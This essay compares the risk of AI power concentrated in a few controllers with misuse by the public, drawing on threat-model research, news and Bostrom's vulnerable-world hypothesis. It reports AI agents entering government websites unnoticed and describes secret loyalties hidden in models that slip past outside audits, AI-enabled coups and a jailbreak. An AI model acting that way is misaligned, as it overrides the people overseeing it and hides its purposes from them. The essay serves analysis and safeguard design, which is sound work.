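# Concentrated control of advanced AI and misuse by the public: the evidence on which is the greater threat

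## The two claims and the terms they use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Very few organisations can build one. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to a Stanford University figure cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). The best-known makers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But almost anyone with an internet connection can use some version of these companies' models.

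People who worry about AI disagree over which danger is greater. Some worry most about controllers, the people or bodies with the power to decide how to train, instruct, release or withdraw a model. Controllers include company executives and a government that can order a model off the market. Others worry most about public misuse, meaning harmful use of AI by people who have access to it but do not control it, such as a fraudster with a chatbot subscription or a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate.

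### What each side claims

The case against concentrated control of AI rests on the fact that rulers and owners have long had to bargain with other people, because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and run offices. If AI can do those jobs, whoever controls it can stop bargaining, and everyone else may have nothing left to withhold. That arrangement could last a very long time.

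*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Power is concentrated when only a few people have that ability. Concentration comes in degrees, and Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when AI lets a small group acquire enough power to disempower most people, and that power entrenches itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. A company that dominates the chatbot market has concentrated power in the ordinary sense, but a competitor or a court could still reduce that power.

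The extreme version is most common among researchers on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which global problems to work on, published the profile *Extreme power concentration*, which ranks it among the world's most pressing problems. One route the profile describes is an AI-enabled coup, in which AI replaces the human supporters that plotters would otherwise need.

Human rights officials and competition campaigners tend to hold a milder version of this claim, focused on the present. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Colville (2026) makes the campaigners' case in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, arguing that a few corporations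 could gain extraordinary power by owning agents, the programs that book, buy and choose on a person's behalf.

The argument that public misuse is the greater threat begins with the skill that serious harm requires. Breaking into a bank's computers or making a dangerous pathogen takes years of training, which most people with bad intentions never acquire. A capable model makes some of that skill available to anyone who asks. Even if only a tiny fraction of users want to do harm, that can still be many people, and one person might be enough to cause mass harm with the worst weapons. Much of the lesser harm requires no further advances, since people already use AI for fraud and faked images. The strength of the claim depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

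Well-known people don't fit well into two camps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that he feared a future in which a few companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say. He argued that fear of AI's dangers could bring this about, because frightened people will trade liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, interpreted this as a criticism of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had warned in June that his company's Mythos model could wreak havoc in finance and infrastructure if it fell into the wrong hands.

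Both men fear concentrated power, though in different hands, so they do not represent opposing sides. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) names as his primary concern authoritarian governments that build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Cyberattacks and biological attacks are his secondary concern, in the part of the statement that Davison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*. Both men also run companies that stand to gain or lose depending on which threat is judged greater.

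*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, also doesn't fully separate the two claims. It counts eight speakers who locate the danger in human misuse rather than in AI acting on its own, and seven who fear that concentrated AI will enable authoritarian control. These numbers are too small to show which view is more common. The study also counts surveillance as "human misuse", and because governments and companies do most surveillance, some of the eight may be worried about the powerful rather than the public.

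### Where control sits

Control over AI is spread over several layers, with different people at each. Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia sells most of the specialised processors that AI needs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. Governments also have some control over this layer, because they can decide which countries may buy. Amodei wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

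The chips go into data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold the largest share of the world's AI computing capacity. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models in data centres, deciding what goes into the training and which requests a model should refuse. A developer may rent its machines from a cloud company or, like Google, own them.

The rules of access come last. They determine who may use the model, from which country, at what price and for what purpose, and the developer writes most of them into its terms of service. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance because users cannot negotiate the contract, yet it can determine matters of public importance, such as what research they may do with a model or when they lose their account. Marciniak also counts distribution as a layer. A company that already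 owns the operating system, the search engine or the office software can put its own model in front of people who were not looking for one.

Looking at only one layer can mislead. A customer may be able to choose among several models that all run on the same supplier's chips in the same company's data centres. Marciniak argues that a wide choice of products can coexist with concentrated power over the infrastructure behind them.

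### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. With a closed model, the maker keeps the weights on machines it controls. Users send requests and receive answers, so the maker can watch for abuse, suspend an account, change the model's behaviour or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own or rented machines and modify it. The maker cannot supervise that use or take the copies back. Most major Chinese AI companies release their models this way. OpenAI has published two open-weight models but keeps its strongest ones closed, and Anthropic had published none as of August 2026.

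Open weights reduce control over models but have little effect on control over the layers below, because running a large model still takes a lot of computing power that somebody has to sell.

### Accountability for wealth and for decisions

Critics of concentration often complain that AI companies are not accountable, but the word can mean many things. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, defines it narrowly enough that one can check whether it exists. An actor is accountable to a forum when it must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

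Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if no one ever imposes them. They can include fines, bad publicity, and the forum's power to block or amend a decision. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

This definition excludes some things that are often called accountability. A company that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone if nobody in particular has the right to question it. Consulting people beforehand is participation, which may be valuable, but Bovens uses accountability to mean answering for conduct after the fact. Daly notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, which is a proposal for participation.

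A recent case illustrates the definition. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to each company's board, and no public body can see the results or punish a breach. This arrangement has actors and perhaps some explaining, but no outside forum that can impose consequences.

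For wealth, the test is who gains from AI and who can claim a share. A person who uses a free chatbot gains something but has no claim on the company's profits. Marciniak finds more generally that the benefits spread widely while the returns and the decisions stay with a few. Higher output per worker can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, larger profits or fewer jobs, depending partly on competition, taxation and collective bargaining. Tax authorities and trade unions are therefore forums in Bovens's sense, provided they can make an owner explain and then pay.

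Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. 80,000 Hours worries that this reason would disappear if AI companies came to supply the vast majority of public revenue. The tax authority would still exist on paper as a forum for judging those companies, but it would depend on their money.

For decisions, the test is who chooses and who can reverse the choice. If a model provider suspends the account of a small firm that runs its customer service on the model, the suspension is only a nuisance if the firm can move to another provider in an afternoon. Marciniak sees the greatest risk where four conditions meet, none of which is the provider's size alone: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, they cannot see how it decides, and they have no effective way to get the decision reviewed.

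A government can also override a company's decisions about its models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users scan code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models had launched three days earlier and that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

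So someone outside the company could reverse the release very quickly. It is less clear whether this was accountability, because the directive came abruptly and with little documentation, and the release was reversed before there could be much explanation or questioning. The government was also acting as a controller itself, which raises the question of which court or legislature could make it explain its actions.

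### Two meanings of security

Both sides say they want security, but they often mean different things by it. One meaning is protection from people who misuse AI. The usual remedies are refusals built into the model, checks on customers, monitoring and limits on access. When someone misuses AI, the technology may be working exactly as its maker intended. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human misuse from organisational failure partly for this reason, and argue that the two need not share the same safeguards.

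The other meaning is protection from failure, theft or abuse at the controller. An outage or hidden fault at one supplier can affect all its customers at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that when many companies rely on the same three AI providers, their failures could become correlated. A thief might copy the model's weights, or an insider might give the model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The company may also lose track of its own systems. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that some of its agents had got into the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Görgen reports that the company had not noticed.

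Shutting out suspicious customers does nothing about any of this. It may even increase the danger, because when a capability is held in only one place, a thief or a government that wants it has a single target to break into or pressure. Stead and Hobbs list the hacking or forcible seizure of AI systems among the sudden routes to concentrated power.

### One example: whether to publish the weights

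Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and must decide whether to publish its weights.

If the company publishes the weights, a hospital can run the model on machines of its choosing, check its own systems and keep its data private. No company can later raise the price of the model or cut the hospital off, and an order like the one of 12 June could not recall the copies. But a criminal can get the same model on the same terms. He can try to remove its refusals, and no one at the company sees what he asks for. The company also can't recall the copies if the model proves more dangerous than it thought.

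If the company keeps the weights, it can refuse access to the criminal, or at least make his work harder, but it can also refuse access to the hospital. The strictest form of this control is restricted release, where the company gives a model only to organisations it has selected. The company, and any government able to give it orders, then has a capability that most of the world lacks. Keeping the weights therefore reduces the threat of public misuse but adds to the threat of concentrated control, and releasing them does the reverse.

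Companies argued about this publicly in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX soon added their names. According to the letter, open systems help "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

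Anthropic did not join them at the time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, remarked that Anthropic had made much the same argument for itself in June, when the US government switched off its best model. Amodei replied to the critics that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wanted mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the quarrel suggested. It concerns what should happen when a model fails such a test.

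The same difficulty appears on a larger scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies eventually run one joint frontier project, which would reduce the incentive for rivals to cut corners on safety. But it would also reduce the number of leading projects in the world from perhaps four to perhaps one, which the paper acknowledges would be a further concentration of power that would need strong congressional and judicial oversight.

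80,000 Hours worries about concentration but concedes that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. However, it doubts that we must always choose between preventing concentration and preventing misuse. Developers could share the best capabilities widely when that is safe and, when it is not, with several trusted parties such as Congress and outside auditors. Better security inside AI companies would also help with both problems, because the measures that protect model weights from theft make it harder for insiders to tamper with them.

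### Records and forecasts

Misuse leaves records such as complaints from fraud victims, faked images in circulation and traces of attacks in company logs. Ordinary concentration also leaves records, in sales figures and court files. Extreme concentration has not happened, so the evidence for it has to come from history, reasoning about mechanisms, and expert judgement such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the views of 272 specialists. 80,000 Hours itself calls the economic routes it describes "quite speculative". A count of incidents will therefore tend to favour the claim about misuse, whichever danger is greater. The worst kinds of misuse, such as a biological attack that kills very many people, are also forecasts. Sienicki and Sienicki's warning that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway applies to them too.

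## The argument that control by a few escapes accountability

No small group has yet used AI to escape accountability, so those who argue against concentrated control have to explain how one could. They start from the fact that rulers and owners depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, desert, strike or deliberately work badly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with human beings. It traces much of modern government to states' dependence on people, arguing that states paid for schools and extended political rights because they wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army.

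The possibility of refusal also helps explain why coups are so rare in established democracies. In the 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher draws on a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army is already behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers believe it and join the coup. This is much harder to pull off in a country like the United States, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

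A machine soldier has no comrades to worry about, and an obedient one will not refuse its controller's orders. This also puts accountability in Bovens's sense at risk, because a court can punish a ruler only if someone will enforce the judgment.

The ruler may become dependent on AI instead. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research showing that rulers both need their armed forces and fear them. AI makes the state more capable but also dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The argument therefore applies to the heads of AI companies as well as to presidents.

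Sienicki and Sienicki object that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must show how the influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail. The most detailed attempt to show this is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that can run robots and surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. This was far beyond any system that existed when they wrote. They identify three risk factors.

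### AI staff loyal to one leader

A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but whoever specifies an AI system's behaviour decides whom it obeys. Forethought does not expect AI to be unconditionally loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders will push for AI that is loyal to them, and they may have a respectable argument. The US president is commander-in-chief, and existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legality to its human operators, so robots that obey the president would continue normal practice. During a confrontation with a rival power, few people would want to delay deployment to argue about it. Davidson thinks such a robot army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

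From there, a coup would take little cunning. The president could ignore a court ruling and use the robots to disperse the crowds that gathered. Opponents would see that nobody could stop this and start to adapt. The whole army would not have to be automated or loyal. Davidson suggests that 10 per cent could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. In the civil service, AI officials could enforce laws selectively against the president's opponents without anyone leaking the instruction. The president could later replace the allies who had helped.

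Forethought's main safeguard is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders and to divide command so that no single person controls enough weapons for a coup. Each officer could command a small group of machines, or a large group could act only on orders that several officials had approved. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home. It also wants an off-switch that works whatever the AI has learned.

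Instructing AI systems to "follow the law" does not settle what they should do when a president and a supreme court disagree about what the law is. A committee could decide, but if the systems deferred to it completely, it could use them to take power. By contrast, an army would probably ignore a human court that gave itself parliament's powers. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules against a very large number of unusual cases before deployment, which would help but would not settle who has the final word.

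### Secret loyalties

A company executive cannot openly ask an army to buy robots that obey the company, but could have a secret loyalty built into them. Forethought describes a way to do this without any other person having to know. The executive first replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI, then orders it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model builds the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the military buys systems that one of these models designed, and the executive can turn them against the government.

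Davidson concedes that secretly building control into AI systems would be technically difficult. Training leaves records, and a better test invented five years later could expose the plot in a stored model. He also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems, rather than a general-purpose chatbot, for tasks such as flying drones. The hidden control would have to survive in enough of these systems, despite contractors and officers who are already looking for Chinese sabotage. A president who wants loyal machines faces less of this difficulty, since he can demand them openly and claim that he is entitled to them.

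Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised another obstacle. A company that can train an AI to conceal its loyalties should worry that the AI is concealing something from the company too. Davidson replied that an AI's ability to deceive is not evidence that it wants to deceive its maker, and that the company could keep private tests that the AI had never learned to pass. But he accepted that a plotter would need to spread the AI through the military quickly, which a company worried about losing control of it would hesitate to do. This worry restrains only companies that take the risk seriously.

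The proposed safeguards are mostly checks on the people who build the model. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. It also wants different teams to control different stages of development, the company to record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights to reveal later tampering, and armies to buy from several developers. Access to the training data seems especially important. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits that only tested the models from the outside mostly missed secret loyalties the researchers had built in, while checks of the training data caught them reliably. However, the executive whom auditors should suspect may also decide what they can see.

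### Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities

The third risk factor arises if a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, even if the government and army don't use the plotter's AI. Forethought expects this to happen partly because rising costs will leave fewer companies at the frontier, and partly because access will narrow inside those companies. In April 2025, employees could use versions with few safeguards, and the public got a restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to limit even their employees' access. If AI also takes over the research, senior executives may be the only people with full access, or a head of state may demand it on national security grounds.

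These few people could use the AI to hack into an army's autonomous weapons. If one company's models had designed most of those weapons, many would probably share the same flaws. The group could instead use the AI to design and build new weapons without human workers who might report the plan. A politician could use the AI more conventionally, taking its advice on how to win elections, find legal loopholes and remove checks on their power one at a time.

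The safeguard is to share access, but how widely depends on the capability. Forethought would normally give the public access to AI strategic advice. It would give hacking ability first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep military research restricted but overseen by several government bodies. When a capability is too dangerous for the public, both Forethought and 80,000 Hours would give it to several trusted parties rather than one, although somebody still has to choose those parties.

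When Filan asked, Davidson knew of no arms maker that had used its own fighter planes to stage a coup. Planes have needed pilots, whom the military trains and who are committed to the law, but autonomous weapons would remove that need. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude, whereas a single dominant AI developer could act alone. Davidson still calls company coups the more speculative kind, because they have so little precedent. The nearest examples involve rich American companies in very poor countries.

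Physical construction is another obstacle. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at about one to three years, even without permit delays. One of the fastest, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, took ten months. In their example, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and use three quarters of their capacity to do it, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. A government would have time to notice a private army that depended on this kind of growth.

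But some weapons need little industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Hacking weapons that an army already owns requires no factory. Physical limits therefore protect people much better against a company that tries to out-build the state than against one that hacks the state's weapons.

A determined leader could also remove many of these safeguards before trying to seize power. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who act only when power is easy to seize. This is plausible for an executive with a suspicious board, but less so for a popular president who has already filled the courts with supporters.

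### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people gradually lose influence through decisions that may each be legal and sensible, without anyone seizing power. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its competitors are doing the same. A ministry automates to save money, and an army automates because other armies have. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes the next round of replacement easier.

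Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep governments and markets working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The other is unintended, and comes from governments and firms depending on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence has mattered, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Deliberate action also loses force when the dependence disappears. A strike does an employer little harm if AI can do the work. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and lose less by ignoring voters.

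Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can work in either direction, so the state may not correct the economy, and public opinion may not correct the state. The tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes for decades, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

This account raises a different accountability problem from a coup, because there is no plotter for a parliament to summon and no particular day when the harm took place. Audits for secret loyalties wouldn't help, since every AI system could be doing what its lawful owner asked. The account also only partly supports the claim that a few people will rule. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems that work too fast, and on too large a scale, for any human to oversee. Company owners might then have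 little control either.

People earn money by working, and firms make what those people want to buy. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work, most of the income goes to whoever owns the AI, the machines and the land. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ownership is already much more unequal than income, and people who owned little would find it increasingly difficult to gain influence through hard work.

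Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose out economically. In a relative loss, people live comfortably but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In an absolute loss, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. Redistribution could prevent much of the absolute loss, and they propose progressive taxes on AI revenue. But they warn that redistribution would give the state leverage over citizens who live on its payments, and that those citizens would no longer have leverage over the state.

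One response is to tax AI before that leverage disappears. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that depends on AI taxes to states that depend on oil income, and concludes that legislators should act while governments still have a reason to care about their workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic. It expects people to keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and says governments can direct money to those who lose their jobs. Taxing AI might even do less economic damage than taxing people, since people may work less when taxed and AI systems may not.

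The disagreement is about how much power a vote gives people who have nothing else to withhold from their government. It gives them a great deal as long as officials and police carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that a government's incentive to serve the public would weaken. They do not show that every government would then serve the public less, and one with enormous AI revenues might easily afford to be generous.

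*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds the objection that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI disrupted economies and governments on this scale, the disruption might also cut off the investment and electricity that AI needs. This makes the final stage less certain, but people could lose a good deal of influence before then.

### How a short lead could become a large one

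Both accounts would be less worrying if several companies stayed level. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But she is concerned that when AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a lead of a few months would amount to much more progress than it does now.

An illustration makes the arithmetic clear. The numbers are invented, as Cotra gives no figure for the speed-up. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. A's AI takes over the research, and A begins to progress at ten times the usual pace. B reaches the same point three months later. By then A has made

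3 months × 10 = 30 months of ordinary progress.

Company B is still only three months behind on the calendar, but that now equals two and a half years of progress at the usual pace. This gap in capability stays the same if both companies continue at ten times the usual pace, and widens if progress keeps accelerating.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show the widening with a toy model of two economies that follow the same path, one of them slightly ahead. Each grows as e^(tⁿ), where t is time and n is greater than 1, and the leader is ahead by an amount of time c. The ratio of the leader's economy to the other is then

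e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ).

With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, even though its lead in time stays the same.

How much a lead matters depends on the size of the speed-up. At twice the usual pace, a three-month lead would equal only six months of ordinary progress. Some steps also cannot go faster. If a weapon needs a factory that takes a year to build, company B will know how to design the same weapon long before company A can use it. A short lead is most dangerous where the advantage takes effect quickly, as in hacking or further AI research. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones, and the same speed-up would put them further behind.

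The leader could also try to extend its lead. Forethought mentions buying up chips, sabotaging competitors and lobbying for restrictions on them. In Cotra's worst case, only the leading company's AI is good enough to protect anyone from that same AI, so the police and the military have to rely on the company they most need to watch.

Keeping several companies level would seem to be the obvious remedy, but Cotra sees two problems with it. It is difficult to engineer, and a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two other proposals:

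1. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model that they use internally.
2. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this.

Both would need an outside body to verify that companies comply.

Cotra's first proposal might conflict with slowing the race, though she does not say so. If rivals could buy the leader's best model, they could use it to speed up their own research, and the race would tighten again. The proposal would also rule out restricted release for any model that the company itself uses. A company with an AI exceptionally good at hacking would have to sell it to the public or stop using it. The second proposal avoids that choice, but it would still be difficult to decide what the law requires when institutions disagree.

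### Governments as a check and as a danger

A government that sees a company becoming too powerful can take it to court, seize its data centres or order it to withdraw a model, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. The company also depends on others for much of what it needs, and no single organisation controls the whole chain from model to deployment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). These limits are a serious objection to any scenario in which a chief executive simply takes over.

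Governments may become less able to restrain AI companies over time, however. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain AI in general, predicts that richer companies will lobby harder and may use their own AI to sway the public. It reports that one AI company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Countries may also refuse lasting restraint unless they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. A government therefore has its best chance of restraining a company early, before its army and ministries depend on that company.

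The most forceful intervention would be to bring frontier development into one state project. Forethought accepts that this could ease the race and protect models better against theft, but argues that it would increase the risk of a coup because no outside developer would be skilled enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best capabilities, and a single hidden flaw could affect every system that the government and the army use. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. In that case, it wants courts and legislative committees to oversee the project and several companies to sell access to its models.

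Davidson is especially worried about countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, whose leaders have removed many of the limits on their power without AI. Moving power from companies to governments would reduce the danger only where something still limits the government.

### What company leaders have said

The people who hold this power have expressed unease about it. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Wheatley reported that Sam Altman said in August that people should "deeply control the future".

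Such statements are weak evidence that the danger is real, and weaker evidence that the speakers would give up power. Both men are competing for customers and for influence over regulation. Amodei says that warnings are not in Anthropic's commercial interest, but warning about a product's power also advertises it. Neither motive makes the statements false, and the two men know more than most people about what their companies can do. Still, their expressions of discomfort give no outsider the right to question or overrule them. The pledge would cost the founders a great deal, but giving away a fortune does not require giving up control of a company.

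### Why Davidson ranks coups above terrorism

Davidson compares the two threats directly and considers AI-enabled coups more important than either AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological attacks by terrorists who use AI. He argues that a great many people want power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, while very few people want to kill everyone and nearly everyone with power has an interest in stopping those who do. He also finds it easier to imagine a coup with permanent effects than a pathogen that causes human extinction, especially if AI helps develop defences.

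He added that he had not thought about the comparison in depth. The comparison also assumes that it will not be very hard to keep dangerous models away from the few people who would use them for mass murder, which people on the other side of the dispute would reject.

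## The argument that misuse by the public is the main threat

People who consider misuse by the public the main threat agree with Davidson that very few people want to kill everyone, but they expect dangerous capabilities to reach millions of users.

### The argument from numbers

Suppose n people have access to a dangerous AI capability, and each has the same small chance, p, of causing a disaster with it. Any one of them causes no disaster with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

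1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Two illustrations, with invented numbers, show how this works.

Illustration 1: a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster.

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Illustration 2: five controllers each have a 2 per cent chance of using AI to seize power.

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.10, or 10 per cent.

Each controller here is 20,000 times as dangerous as each user, yet disaster is much more likely to come from the public. With ten million users, such a disaster would be almost certain. The argument holds even if 999,999 in every million people are harmless.

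But nobody knows the real values of p, the chance that a given person tries and succeeds. If p were 18 per cent for each controller, the two groups would pose the same risk. When Davidson says that a great many people want power, he is in effect arguing that p is high for controllers.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all disasters as equally harmful. On average, the million users cause one disaster and the five controllers cause a tenth of one, so a seizure of power would have to do ten times as much harm as a disaster caused by users for the two threats to be equal. It is easy to imagine a seizure of power doing ten times as much harm as a long blackout, but much harder to imagine it doing ten times as much as a pandemic.

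Some harms are also easier to undo than others. A bank can refund stolen money. Nobody can bring back the victims of a pathogen, but the survivors can rebuild and change the rules. People living under an entrenched regime may never be able to do either.

People also do not act independently. News of one attack can inspire others, and a published jailbreak helps many attackers at once. If all million users acted as one, the chance of any disaster would fall to one in a million, but a million disasters would happen together. Real behaviour falls between full independence and this extreme, so years without a disaster are more likely than the formula suggests, and bad years are worse. Controllers also influence each other. They may hold each other back, or one company's bid for power may provoke another's.

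Defence may matter most, because the p in the formula is the chance of succeeding, which is lower than the chance of trying. If defences stop nine attempts in ten, the figure for the public falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, the same as for the five controllers. Much of the dispute over access to AI is about whether such defences exist.

### From the vulnerable world to restricted models

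The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

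Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so they were not what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

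Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing harm, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to this group. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

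The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization. Making people less violent would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know whether devastation would take one willing person or many thousands, and halving the group helps only if the number needed falls between its new size and its old one.

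Besides misuse by the public, Bostrom describes another vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something destructive, such as launching a nuclear first strike that the other side could not answer. Because there are so few of these actors, there would be little cause for alarm if only one leader in a million would ever strike, but there is much more if the incentives would tempt an ordinary leader. This is close to Davidson's argument about coups.

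Fully preventing the first kind of danger would give a few people the kind of power that the other side fears. Bostrom argues that to stop every individual, a state might need to watch everyone all the time. He imagines a device around each person's neck that sends video and sound to AI monitors. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and leaves open whether it would be worth having.

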